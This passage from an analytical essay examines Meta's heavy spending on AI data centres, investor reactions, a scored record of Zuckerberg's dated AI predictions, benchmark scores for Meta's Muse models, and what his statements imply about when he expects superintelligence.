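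By Zuckerberg's account, Meta should have been able to survive a disappointing model, because advertising would use the chips. Li seems to have been more worried about failure. Witman reported that she warned Wang at the end of 2025 that "this model has to work".

Both could be right about different amounts. Li had said on the October call that the core business could use more capacity profitably. She may have thought that advertising could absorb a modest surplus, but not the $100 billion or $200 billion that Zuckerberg was then discussing. The account is also Wang's recollection of a private conversation, and Li, as finance chief, had good reason to frighten him because he was responsible for the model.

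The simple rule leaves out the factor she warned about, which is whether Meta will have a frontier model when superintelligence arrives. Suppose that being prepared is worth $1,000 billion to Meta only if it has such a model, and that the chance of this is one in four. The expected loss from being unprepared falls to $250 billion. With 60 per cent of the cost recoverable, the threshold rises from 7 per cent to 80 / 330, or about 24 per cent. A good model therefore makes the same data centres a much better bet, even if it doesn't make superintelligence arrive any sooner. By this reasoning, the bet has improved since her warning because Meta now has Muse Wonder.

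Li partly disagreed with this in July. She thought Meta's billions of users and millions of business customers would give it valuable uses for AI whether or not its models were at the frontier. She said having frontier models would open new markets for which Meta might need even more computing power.

### Investors' objections and Meta's replies

Zuckerberg first made the case for front-loading on Meta's October 2025 call, telling analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." Meta's shares plunged afterward because shareholders worried that the spending would not pay off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

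Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan said on that call that he appreciated the front-loading strategy, but asked how Meta was weighing it against earnings and free cash flow, and whether it had a target for how much cash it would keep. Li had no target to share and said the main priority was having the computing power to succeed at AI. Her answer was honest but gave shareholders no limit for judging the next increase in spending.

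Analysts were calmer than shareholders. Debra Aho Williamson of Sonata Insights told Newsday that the spending was "absolutely massive" but that revenue growth of 26 per cent showed Meta's use of AI in advertising was working. Revenue also grew by 26 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That is impressive for a company of Meta's size, though shareholders might have hoped for faster growth from much higher spending. Meta says some of the new products will take longer to make money, and a data centre earns nothing until it opens.

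Other doubts concern Zuckerberg's record. Thompson, who supports the investment in AI, thinks Zuckerberg lost much of his credibility with investors by spending over $100 billion on Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and glasses, with little to show for it. He thinks Zuckerberg should present AI mainly as a way to improve advertising. But he also credits Zuckerberg for Meta's heavy spending on chips in 2022, which investors disliked but which looked very wise once ChatGPT appeared shortly afterwards. Investors can be right or wrong about Zuckerberg's long-term projects, so neither case settles whether the present bet is a good one.

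Investors were still undecided a year after the argument for front-loading. Meta's shares rose more than 5 per cent in after-hours trading when it published its results on 21 October 2026, Gerut reported. By the end of the next day they were down 7 per cent. Phillips linked the fall to growing concern about the cost of data centres, and pointed out that issuing new shares would dilute existing holders while borrowing would add expense and risk.

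In July an analyst asked Zuckerberg whether Meta could rely on other companies' open models instead of paying to build its own. He said no, because open models were not as good and Meta could not be sure they would always be available. He admitted that the effort was "a big bet", but thought that people who invested in it would feel very good about it over time.

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so shareholders can't make him stop. But they can refuse to buy more shares, which matters much more now that Meta may need their money. At July's price of about $561, raising $95 billion would take about 169 million new shares, or 6.7 per cent of existing shares. If the price halved, it would take twice as many. Investors who doubt the case for front-loading could therefore make it more expensive.

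## Zuckerberg's dated predictions and the models that followed

Investors deciding whether to trust Zuckerberg's case for spending can look at his earlier predictions about AI. Several had dates, most of which have passed. He predicted fairly well what AI would be able to do within a year or two. His one clear miss was about how Meta's own models would rank.

### How to score a prediction

The predictions below concern AI, have some kind of deadline and describe something an outsider could in principle observe. A prediction is met if it came true by its deadline in the ordinary sense of its words, and partly met if only one part of it, or only one natural reading, came true. A prediction is too vague to judge when the answer depends on a measure it doesn't specify.

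Some of these statements are targets, not forecasts, and deserve a little more leniency.

### Three predictions for 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg predicted that Llama 4 would become the leading AI model that year, that the Meta AI assistant would reach a billion people, and that an AI would be able to do the work of a mid-level engineer.

Zuckerberg was wrong about Llama 4, as its poor ranking on LMArena showed. Goldman wrote in January 2026 that Meta had fallen behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

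Zuckerberg was right about Meta AI, which had a billion monthly users by May 2025. But Meta had put the assistant inside apps that more than three billion people already opened every day, and anyone who asked it one question a month counted as a user. The prediction depended mostly on distribution, which Meta is very good at, so the assistant could reach a billion people without being the best.

The prediction about engineers is harder to score because, besides writing code, a mid-level engineer clarifies vague requests, notices when a change will break something elsewhere, and can work unsupervised for a week. On Meta's July 2026 call, Zuckerberg told investors that the market for coding agents had grown very quickly over the previous year, and he called it the first real market for agents. But he also said that engineers were willing to put in the work to make these agents useful, and that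 many early agents took "a bunch of fiddling" and might break down over time, which suggests they were less dependable than a mid-level engineer.

By the end of 2025, AI could do much of the coding but probably not the whole job, so the prediction partly came true for the industry. It did not come true if it required Meta to build the AI itself, since the company released no new flagship model between Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

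### Measuring "most code"

In spring 2025, Zuckerberg predicted that AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI work within 12 to 18 months. That put the deadline between spring and autumn 2026.

"Most" means more than half, but the share depends on what is counted. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines to its software in a month. AI agents wrote 7,000 of them, including many routine tests, and people wrote 3,000.

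- **By lines added,** AI wrote 70 per cent.
- **By lines that last,** the share is lower if the team soon replaces more of the AI's work. If it rewrites 2,500 of the AI's lines and 300 of the people's within three months, AI wrote 4,500 of the remaining 7,200, or about 63 per cent.
- **By effort,** AI might have done less than half. If its lines would have taken an engineer 60 hours and the people's lines took 90, the AI's share is 40 per cent.

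Lines added is the most sensible standard for this prediction, because it is closest to what "most code" ordinarily means and a company can count it automatically. The count should include only code the team adopted, since an agent can write a hundred versions of a function and throw away 99. It should exclude autocomplete, where the tool finishes a line a person started. It should also cover at least a month, so that one large automated clean-up doesn't decide the result.

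By that standard the prediction has probably come true. Susan Li told investors in July 2026 that payments for other companies' AI were among the main reasons Meta's expenses had grown, which is some indirect evidence that the company relies heavily on AI tools. She didn't say what Meta used that AI for, although coding is the obvious candidate. But without a published share and a stated way of counting, the verdict is "too vague to judge". Even a confirmed 70 per cent wouldn't show how much of the engineers' work AI had taken over, which matters more for recursive self-improvement.

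### The predictions about Meta Superintelligence Labs

The June 2025 memo tasked the new laboratory with reaching the frontier "in the next year or so". Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, fifteen and a half months later. That meets the target if "or so" covers the extra three and a half months, which seems fair for a laboratory that was starting over.

Zuckerberg made a more detailed prediction on the January 2026 earnings call, saying Meta would start shipping new models over the coming months. Goldman reported that he expected the first ones to be "good", though he thought it mattered more that they would reveal how quickly Meta was improving. After that, he expected Meta to "steadily push the frontier over the course of the year".

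This prediction was riskier than it may look. Zuckerberg made it only a few weeks after Meta was weighing its huge spending commitment at the end of 2025. Recalling those discussions on Cheeky Pint, he said, "We haven't seen the models yet".

Muse Spark came out in April, so Meta kept to the schedule. Zuckerberg set no threshold for "good", but the scores below show that the trajectory was rapid. Meta also pushed the frontier, if that means its best model kept getting better. The evidence is thinner that Meta's models did something no other laboratory's model could do, because they still ranked below Claude models at release. The prediction is partly met, with a few weeks of the year left.

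On the same call, Zuckerberg said 2026 would be the year when "AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work", according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Meta ended September 2026 with 66,000 employees, 12 per cent fewer than three months earlier, according to a translation of the October call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Zuckerberg also said that Muse had gone from an idea on a whiteboard to a finished product in about eight months. But Meta could have cut jobs to pay for data centres, and almost any change at work would count as the start he predicted.

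In July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that people would "soon" have agents working for them around the clock. Meta launched Muse 41 days later. The prediction came true, but it was easy to make, because Meta must have been most of the way through those eight months when he made it.

| Prediction or target | Made | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 becomes the leading model | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
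| Meta AI reaches a billion people | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Met, counting monthly users |
| AI does a mid-level engineer's work | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI work | Spring 2025 | Spring to autumn 2026 | Too vague to judge, but probably true by lines added |
| Meta's new laboratory reaches the frontier | June 2025 | "The next year or so" | Met, a little late |
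| The laboratory's first models show rapid progress | January 2026 | "The coming months" | Met |
| Meta steadily pushes the frontier | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Partly met |
| AI starts to change work dramatically | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Too vague to judge |
| Personal agents arrive | July 2026 | "Soon" | Met |

### How good the Muse models are

Meta rebuilt its assistant around Muse Spark after the model's April release, and by July the assistant's daily users had risen by 60 per cent. That is good evidence of a better product, though some of the increase could have come from the new design. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which it presented as a model for coding and operating a computer, and sold access to it through a new service for developers. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark 1.2 followed in August.

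The most useful independent scores for the later models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. Many of its results are for a model's "max" setting, which lets the model reason the most before it answers.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Rivals on the same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher |
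| 13 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Claude Sonnet 5.5 56 and GPT-6 Astra 53 |
| 9 November | Muse Ember (max) | 36 | Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) scored 36 |

The September result is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the October scores are from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). The November scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), which also gives Muse Wonder a score of 44.

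Meta's models were not getting worse, even though the scores fall from one row to the next. Muse Ember is a small, cheap model, so its score should be lower. Muse Wonder Full is supposed to be much better than Muse Spark 1.3, so the drop from 62 to 56 almost certainly means that Artificial Analysis made the index harder. Comparisons between models make sense only within a row.

Meta did well among the models listed. Five months after Zuckerberg's laboratory released its first model, only two models beat Muse Spark 1.3. By October, only one beat Muse Wonder Full. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) accepted Meta's description of its position, and these scores support that description.

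The table overstates what was available to customers. When Artificial Analysis tested the max version of Muse Spark 1.3, only Meta's partners could use it. The October score is for Muse Wonder Full, which developers can't access through Meta's API.

### Meta's lag in months

A lag is the time between a rival reaching some level of performance and Meta reaching it. The easiest way to estimate it is to find an older rival model that is about as good as Meta's new one.

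In April 2025 the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LMArena. Those models were first released in May and June 2024, so on that evidence Meta was at least ten months behind. The gap would be smaller if LMArena was comparing Maverick with later updates of those models.

For October 2026 a different method works better, because the models with similar scores were all recent. It divides the gap in points by the number of points that the best score gains each month:

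lag in months = points behind the leader / points the leader gains per month

Muse Wonder Full was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the index. If the best score rises by one point a month, Meta was two months behind Anthropic when it launched Muse Wonder. A wide range of assumed rates, from half a point to two points a month, gives a reasonable estimate of one to four months. Meta was slightly ahead of OpenAI on the same index.

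In a year and a half, Meta seems to have cut its lag from about ten months to a few months. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because the two estimates use different tests and LMArena measures what people like as well as what a model can do. Still, Meta caught up a great deal on almost any reading of the scores.

The lag also depends on the task. Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same overall score, but Artificial Analysis found that Muse Ember was well ahead on one coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (40.9 per cent against 32.8), and well behind on another, FrontierCode 2.0 (27.2 against 34.9). Muse Ember also answered only 21.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 34.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5, mostly because it declined to answer 64 per cent of them.

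A larger problem is that these comparisons cover only released models, so they can't show which laboratory has the best model overall, released or not. Suppose two laboratories finish equally good models on the same day, but one releases its model immediately and the other tests for three months. The second will look three months behind. Alexandr Wang says Meta delayed Muse for months, and its rivals may hold back models too.

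### How reliable the predictions have been

Zuckerberg has a decent record on predictions and targets for periods of up to 18 months. Of the nine, one clearly failed, two are too vague to judge, and six came true at least in part. Nine is too few for a meaningful success rate, particularly as some were much easier than others.

Zuckerberg misjudged how Llama 4 would compare with rival models. AI as a whole improved about as fast in 2025 as he had expected, but other companies made the best models. Misjudging this is natural for a chief executive, who can see how much progress his own researchers have made since last year but not what his rivals are about to release. He also has more reason to be optimistic about his own company than about the industry, since he is trying to recruit for it and sell its products.

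Zuckerberg's January 2026 prediction suggests that he became more careful. He had said Llama 4 would lead, but he promised only that the first Muse models would be good and show rapid progress. Meta then did about as well as he had predicted, or slightly better.

None of these predictions tests his judgement about superintelligence, because he could be right about next year's coding agents without knowing how far away it is.

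### Why the lag doesn't date superintelligence

Meta's lag behind the leading laboratory doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive, because that depends on how much progress the leader still has to make. If Meta stays three months behind and the leader builds superintelligence in June 2030, Meta should build it in September 2030. If the leader needs until June 2050, Meta should build it in September 2050.

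Meta's lag behind the leading laboratories could shrink because Meta was improving unusually fast or because the leaders had slowed down, so a shrinking lag doesn't show that AI is progressing quickly. If progress stopped altogether, every competent laboratory would eventually catch up.

If a rival had already reached self-improvement in which each gain is larger than the last, Meta, which started ten months behind, should have found it very hard to catch up. It caught up in about 18 months, so probably nobody had reached that stage by October 2026, at least with a released model.

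If somebody does reach it, a lag of a few months will matter far more than it does now. In the earlier example of growing gains, a rival that is always six months (one cycle) behind scores 112 when the leader scores 120, a hardly noticeable gap. When the leader reaches 449, the rival has only 327.

Meta's position could also affect the date indirectly, by changing how fast other companies are willing to move. Forlini writes that an agreement to "pace" AI development fails if one party doesn't comply, and calls Zuckerberg an accelerationist. Other laboratories could still agree to slow down if the company that refused were a year behind, but this would be much harder if it could overtake them by the spring. Even so, Meta is only one of many influences on the date, which can't be inferred from how far behind the company is.

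### Predictions still open

Zuckerberg's most precise open prediction is about the cost of running Muse. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said Muse was very demanding to run but Meta expected to "improve its cost efficiency by more than 10x in the next year". The deadline is therefore 21 October 2027.

东方财富网 reported this as a tenfold gain in computing efficiency, which is a narrower claim. Computing efficiency improves when the same chips do more work, while cost efficiency also improves when chips or electricity get cheaper, or when Meta gives a task to a smaller model. Zuckerberg's target was for cost, though he may not have intended a distinction, since he talked about "compute efficiency" in a later sentence.

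The easiest way to meet the prediction might be to use smaller models. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task and Muse Ember $0.14, about a fiftieth as much. If Muse had been using Muse Wonder for everything and Meta moved 92 per cent of the tasks to Muse Ember, the average cost would fall to about $0.69, a tenfold improvement, without either model becoming cheaper to run. Users might not notice if the tasks moved were grocery lists, but Muse would get worse if they were difficult negotiations. A fair test would compare the cost of doing the same tasks equally well, and Zuckerberg didn't say what Muse costs now.

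Meta needs a gain of this kind because it wants many more users. Going from the 11 million people who used Muse in early November to a billion would be a 91-fold increase. Even if the cost per person fell by a factor of ten, the total cost would be about nine times today's.

Zuckerberg has made several other predictions that remain open:

- **Smaller models as good as Muse Wonder.** On the October call he said that models with "Muse Wonder-level intelligence" at a lower cost were coming soon. Muse Ember appeared 19 days later and matched Muse Wonder on a test of automating work, but it was eight points behind on the overall index. Either he meant a later model or Meta hasn't managed it yet.
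- **Faster improvement in the apps.** Meta has built a test of how well Muse Wonder can improve its recommendation and advertising systems by itself, and he expects "an increasing rate of improvement" in those systems as the models advance. This would be interesting evidence of AI improving AI, but he gave no deadline. It will be hard to check unless Meta reports the same measure every quarter.
- **Capacity for a billion people.** He said Meta was building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion Muse users "over the next few years".
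- **Billions of personal agents.** In July he called it "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have a personal agent in five years. That suggests a deadline of July 2031, but he immediately added "or whatever period of time you want", which leaves him a way out.
- **Private agents.** The promised encrypted version of Muse is due by the end of 2026, the earliest deadline on this list.

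## What timeline the words and actions imply

Zuckerberg has never named a year for superintelligence, but his repeated comments about how far off it might be point to about 2029. He presented that forecast as his own only in August 2026, and by then he was using "superintelligence" more loosely.

### Acting as if it were two or three years away

The nearest date Zuckerberg has mentioned comes from his interview with Lessin on 15 July 2025. He described an industry debate over whether superintelligence would be possible in three, five or seven years, and said he didn't think anyone knew the answer. He then said Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence were two or three years away, adding, "I believe there's a shot at that." Shein (2025) quoted the "act as if" remark the next day in *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*.

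Zuckerberg was giving a planning assumption, the date Meta should prepare for, so Siegler went too far in concluding that he was more bullish than the people debating whether superintelligence was three, five or seven years away. People who say something has "a shot" of happening usually don't expect it to happen. If Zuckerberg meant it that way, his own best guess in July 2025 was later than the middle of 2028.

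Meta was already acting on that assumption in at least one way. Zuckerberg told Lessin that he didn't want to spend four years putting up concrete buildings, so Meta was installing chips in weatherproof tents. A building started that month and finished in four years would have opened in July 2029, a year after the end of the period he wanted to be ready for. But a company that was short of computing power for its apps would also have had reason to use tents.

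### Converting the words into years

Most of Zuckerberg's other statements depend on what he means by "a few years". On Meta's October 2025 call, he contrasted people who expected superintelligence in "a few years" with others who thought it would take "5, 7 years, or longer", so "a few" must have meant fewer than five. In July, he had described what seems to be the same debate as one between three, five and seven years, so three years is the best single estimate.

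The table gives his main public statements on timing, with "a few years" counted as three from the date he spoke.

| Date | What he said | Kind of statement | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Superintelligence is "coming into sight" | Forecast with no date | None |
| 15 July 2025 | Meta should act as if it will be ready in two to three years | Planning assumption | July 2027 to July 2028 |
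| 30 July 2025, letter | "The rest of this decade" is likely to be the decisive period | Forecast of when people will settle the technology's path | Up to the end of 2029, but not for arrival |
| 30 July 2025, earnings call | It will shape all of Meta's systems over "a few years" | Forecast about Meta's systems | About July 2028 |
| September 2025 | It might be possible in three years when a company had planned for five | Example used to justify a plan | September 2028 or September 2030 |
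| 29 October 2025 | "A few years", or "5, 7 years, or longer" | Report of other people's views | October 2028, October 2030, October 2032 or later |
| January 2026 | 2026 will be "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence" | Target for a product | 2026 |
| 10 August 2026 | People will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years" | Forecast in his own voice | About August 2029 |

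The September example comes from a podcast that Fortune (2025) quoted, and the January remark from Lichtenberg.

The results move a good deal if "a few" means two years or five:

| Statement | Two years | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 call | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| October 2025, earliest group | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2030 |
| August 2026 essay | August 2028 | August 2029 | August 2031 |

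In the October row, "a few years" can't mean five years, because Zuckerberg contrasted people who expected superintelligence in "a few years" with those who said five. He drew no such contrast in August 2026, so the phrase could mean five years there, though that is longer than it usually means.

Only in the August 2026 sentence does Zuckerberg give a forecast of superintelligence that is his own and can be tied to a date. In October 2025 he attributed the whole range to "some people" and "others". He did say he wanted Meta to be "prepared for the most optimistic cases", which hints at his own position. If he considered a few years optimistic, his own estimate was probably later than October 2028. This is weak evidence, because people sometimes call their own view optimistic.

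### Is the date getting closer?

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote "in the next few years". His July 2025 window was by then between eleven months and two years away, so he could have written "in the next year or two" if he had kept to it. If he meant two to three years on both occasions, the window had moved back by the full 13 months between them.

The July 2025 window was the early case that Meta should prepare for, while the August 2026 sentence was about what Zuckerberg expected to happen. He could prepare for an early arrival while expecting a later one, so it would be unfair to call this a missed forecast.

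A better comparison is with the July 2025 earnings call, where Zuckerberg also said "a few years", although he was talking about the effect on Meta's own systems. The phrase is too vague to show whether his expected date changed over a single year. For example, four years from July 2025 and three years from August 2026 both end in the summer of 2029. He may have had one date in mind all along, or he may always feel that superintelligence is about three years off. If he is still writing "in the next few years" in August 2029, the second explanation will look much more likely.

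He did become more committed to the forecast. At first he reported what some people thought, but later he told readers what would happen, without hedging. Meta had released several Muse models in between, so he had some reason to feel more confident.

Zuckerberg also changed what he was forecasting. In July 2025 Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described the new laboratory's mission in almost the same words that September, but found the lab's immediate commercial contribution less clear. By January 2026 Zuckerberg was telling investors that Meta would be delivering personal superintelligence that year. In the October 2026 results, Meta quoted him calling the launches of Muse and Muse Wonder "major milestones" on the way to it. As a product, personal superintelligence can be delivered in stages, whereas AI meets the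 July 2025 definition only once it surpasses people in every way.

The August forecast in Meta's essay is about people using superintelligence "to create and discover extraordinary new things", which could make the implied date earlier or later. A system must be built before people can use it, so on the strict definition the forecast implies that development will finish before August 2029. If the developer then spent six months testing the system, development would need to finish by about February 2029.

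But the same essay also applies the word to systems that are superhuman in a single field, such as law. The forecast is much easier to meet in that sense, and it could come true for one profession years before another. It therefore doesn't help much in estimating when AI will be better than people at everything.

### Three ways to read the record

Zuckerberg might sincerely expect superintelligence around the end of the decade. He might be hedging, with no particular date in mind. Or he might be choosing his words for their effect on recruits, investors and regulators. The table lists what one would expect to see in each case.

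| | Sincere forecast for about 2029 | Hedge with no date | Message to an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | A steady date and growing confidence | Other people's estimates and plenty of exits | Wording that varies with the listener |
| Hiring | Fast and at almost any price | Researchers worth having on any timeline | An ambitious goal, heavily publicised |
| Spending | Chips and power committed up to 2029 | Assets with other uses, and later decisions left open | Large announcements with less money behind them |
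| Release policy | More secrecy as the models improve | Decisions made model by model | Broad promises with exceptions |

The August 2026 sentence is the best evidence that Zuckerberg was making a sincere forecast. It also fits his expectation twelve days earlier that billions of people would have personal agents in about five years, since a few people would presumably use a superintelligent agent before billions did.

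Zuckerberg has also become more optimistic about computing power. In April 2024 he thought that energy limits made a sudden leap in AI unlikely. According to 龙, in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, he said in an interview on 25 September 2026 that Meta was building a five-gigawatt training cluster and that enough computing power could reach AGI by brute force. Someone who believes this can roughly estimate when AGI will arrive from the construction schedule for such a cluster.

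That schedule implies a slightly later date than the essay does. Hyperion, the Louisiana data centre, is due to reach two gigawatts by 2030 and eventually five. If Hyperion is the cluster he meant and AGI needs all five gigawatts, even AGI would arrive after 2030. But he didn't say how much power AGI needs, so two gigawatts might be enough.

Meta's other actions fit a sincere forecast less well. Its spending and fast hiring are what one would expect if the company believed the forecast, but they would also make sense if it were trying to catch up.

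Meta's building plans seem to be weak evidence that Zuckerberg expects superintelligence in the window he gave Lessin. The push for capacity in 2026 and 2027 would have Meta ready by then, but on Meta's July 2026 call Susan Li, the finance chief, explained it by the present shortage of computing capacity. For later years, she wanted to be able to "adjust our investment to the pace of AI adoption". She would have less reason to want that flexibility if Zuckerberg were confident of superintelligence in 2029.

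The release policy fits a belief that superintelligence is near even less well. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark, then published those of a better version six months later. A company with that belief might do this if it considered the better version harmless, but growing secrecy would have been more natural.

Almost everything Zuckerberg said in 2025 about when superintelligence would arrive fits the reading that Meta was hedging. He told Lessin nobody knew the answer, and on the October call he described a use for Meta's data centres however long superintelligence took. On the same call, Li described preparing sites where Meta could add capacity quickly and making partnerships for their "option value". The researchers would be useful on any timeline, and his promise to be careful about open-sourcing let Meta decide about each model separately.

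The August 2026 forecast is harder to explain as a hedge, because Zuckerberg could have reused the non-committal wording from the October call. Perhaps he thought "the next few years" was nearly as safe, since if that means five years, nobody could call it wrong until August 2031. Near the end of the essay, he also called superintelligence the most profound technological advance "we will see in our lifetimes", which would still be true if it arrived in 2060.

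More importantly, people can believe in a date and still hedge in case it is wrong, so the hedge is not a rival explanation. Meta's flexible building plans show that Zuckerberg and Li are unsure when they will need the capacity, but Zuckerberg could still think 2029 is the most likely year.

The timeline can be read as a message to particular audiences, and Zuckerberg's wording has varied with his audience roughly as this reading predicts. He mentioned the nearest date while also recruiting in an interview, where he promised researchers a clean slate and "by far the most compute per researcher". In October 2025, he gave investors a wide range of dates and a plan for each. In his August 2026 essay, which was partly for governments, he asked for faster construction and opposed anything that would delay American models. Both positions sound more urgent if superintelligence is a few years away.

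The explanation is convincing in the case of recruits. Ambitious researchers want to work on superintelligence and would be less excited by a lab that expected it in 2050.

The idea that Zuckerberg talked about superintelligence to please investors is less convincing, because they would probably have preferred to hear about advertising. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 after he argued for building computing capacity early.

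Telling regulators that superintelligence is near is risky. It may persuade them to approve power plants sooner, but it may also persuade them to restrict AI. After Alexandr Wang warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, a congresswoman called for a ban on it. Zuckerberg has been trying to avoid restrictions. In September 2026 he rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that AI companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make their systems safe, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Forlini thought that Muse's arrival at the frontier had ended any hope of such a slowdown. It would have been most convenient for Zuckerberg to say that superintelligence was decades away.

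Meta's openness has followed the predicted pattern fairly well, with a broad promise in 2024 and narrower releases since. Its spending has not, because Meta has spent so much on what it announced that its free cash flow turned negative. Advertising could justify some of that spending, but a wish to impress people could not. Meta also delayed Muse for months, which would be odd if it cared mainly about appearances.

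The most plausible account combines parts of all three. Zuckerberg probably does believe that something he would call superintelligence will arrive around the end of the decade. He is unsure enough to want plans that work if he is wrong, and he emphasises whichever part of the range suits his audience. A near date helps him recruit, which is a reason to trust his words a little less, but it isn't evidence that he privately expects a later one.

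### The implied interval

In the July 2025 interview, Zuckerberg described a timeline of up to mid-2028 as a possibility to prepare for, which suggests that his best guess was later. The August 2026 essay implies August 2028 if "a few" means two years, 2029 if it means three and 2031 if it means five. Together, the interview and essay imply a date between 2028 and 2031, most likely in 2029.

There is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that Zuckerberg's best guess falls in that interval, using the essay's loose sense of superintelligence. Most of the remaining 30 per cent covers later dates or the possibility that he has no date in mind. An earlier date is unlikely, because he would then have had little reason to write "the next few years" in the second half of 2026.

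This is an estimate of what he believes, and the chance that superintelligence will actually arrive between 2028 and 2031 could be much lower. Even if his best guess is 2029, he may well think there is an even chance that it comes later. He has also been badly wrong about his own company's progress. In the September 2026 interview he called the aftermath of Llama 4 the scariest moment, because he had thought Meta was on track and it wasn't. Even a reader who gives his judgement some weight has reason to use a wider interval than his.

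Under Meta's strict definition, the interval has to be later and wider, because an AI could be a superhuman lawyer and programmer for years before it surpassed people at its weakest skill. An interval of about 2029 to 2035 would cover the seven-year estimate Zuckerberg mentioned in October 2025 and allow a few more years. Confidence in it should also be lower, perhaps 50 per cent. Zuckerberg has not given a date of his own that clearly refers to AI surpassing people in every way.
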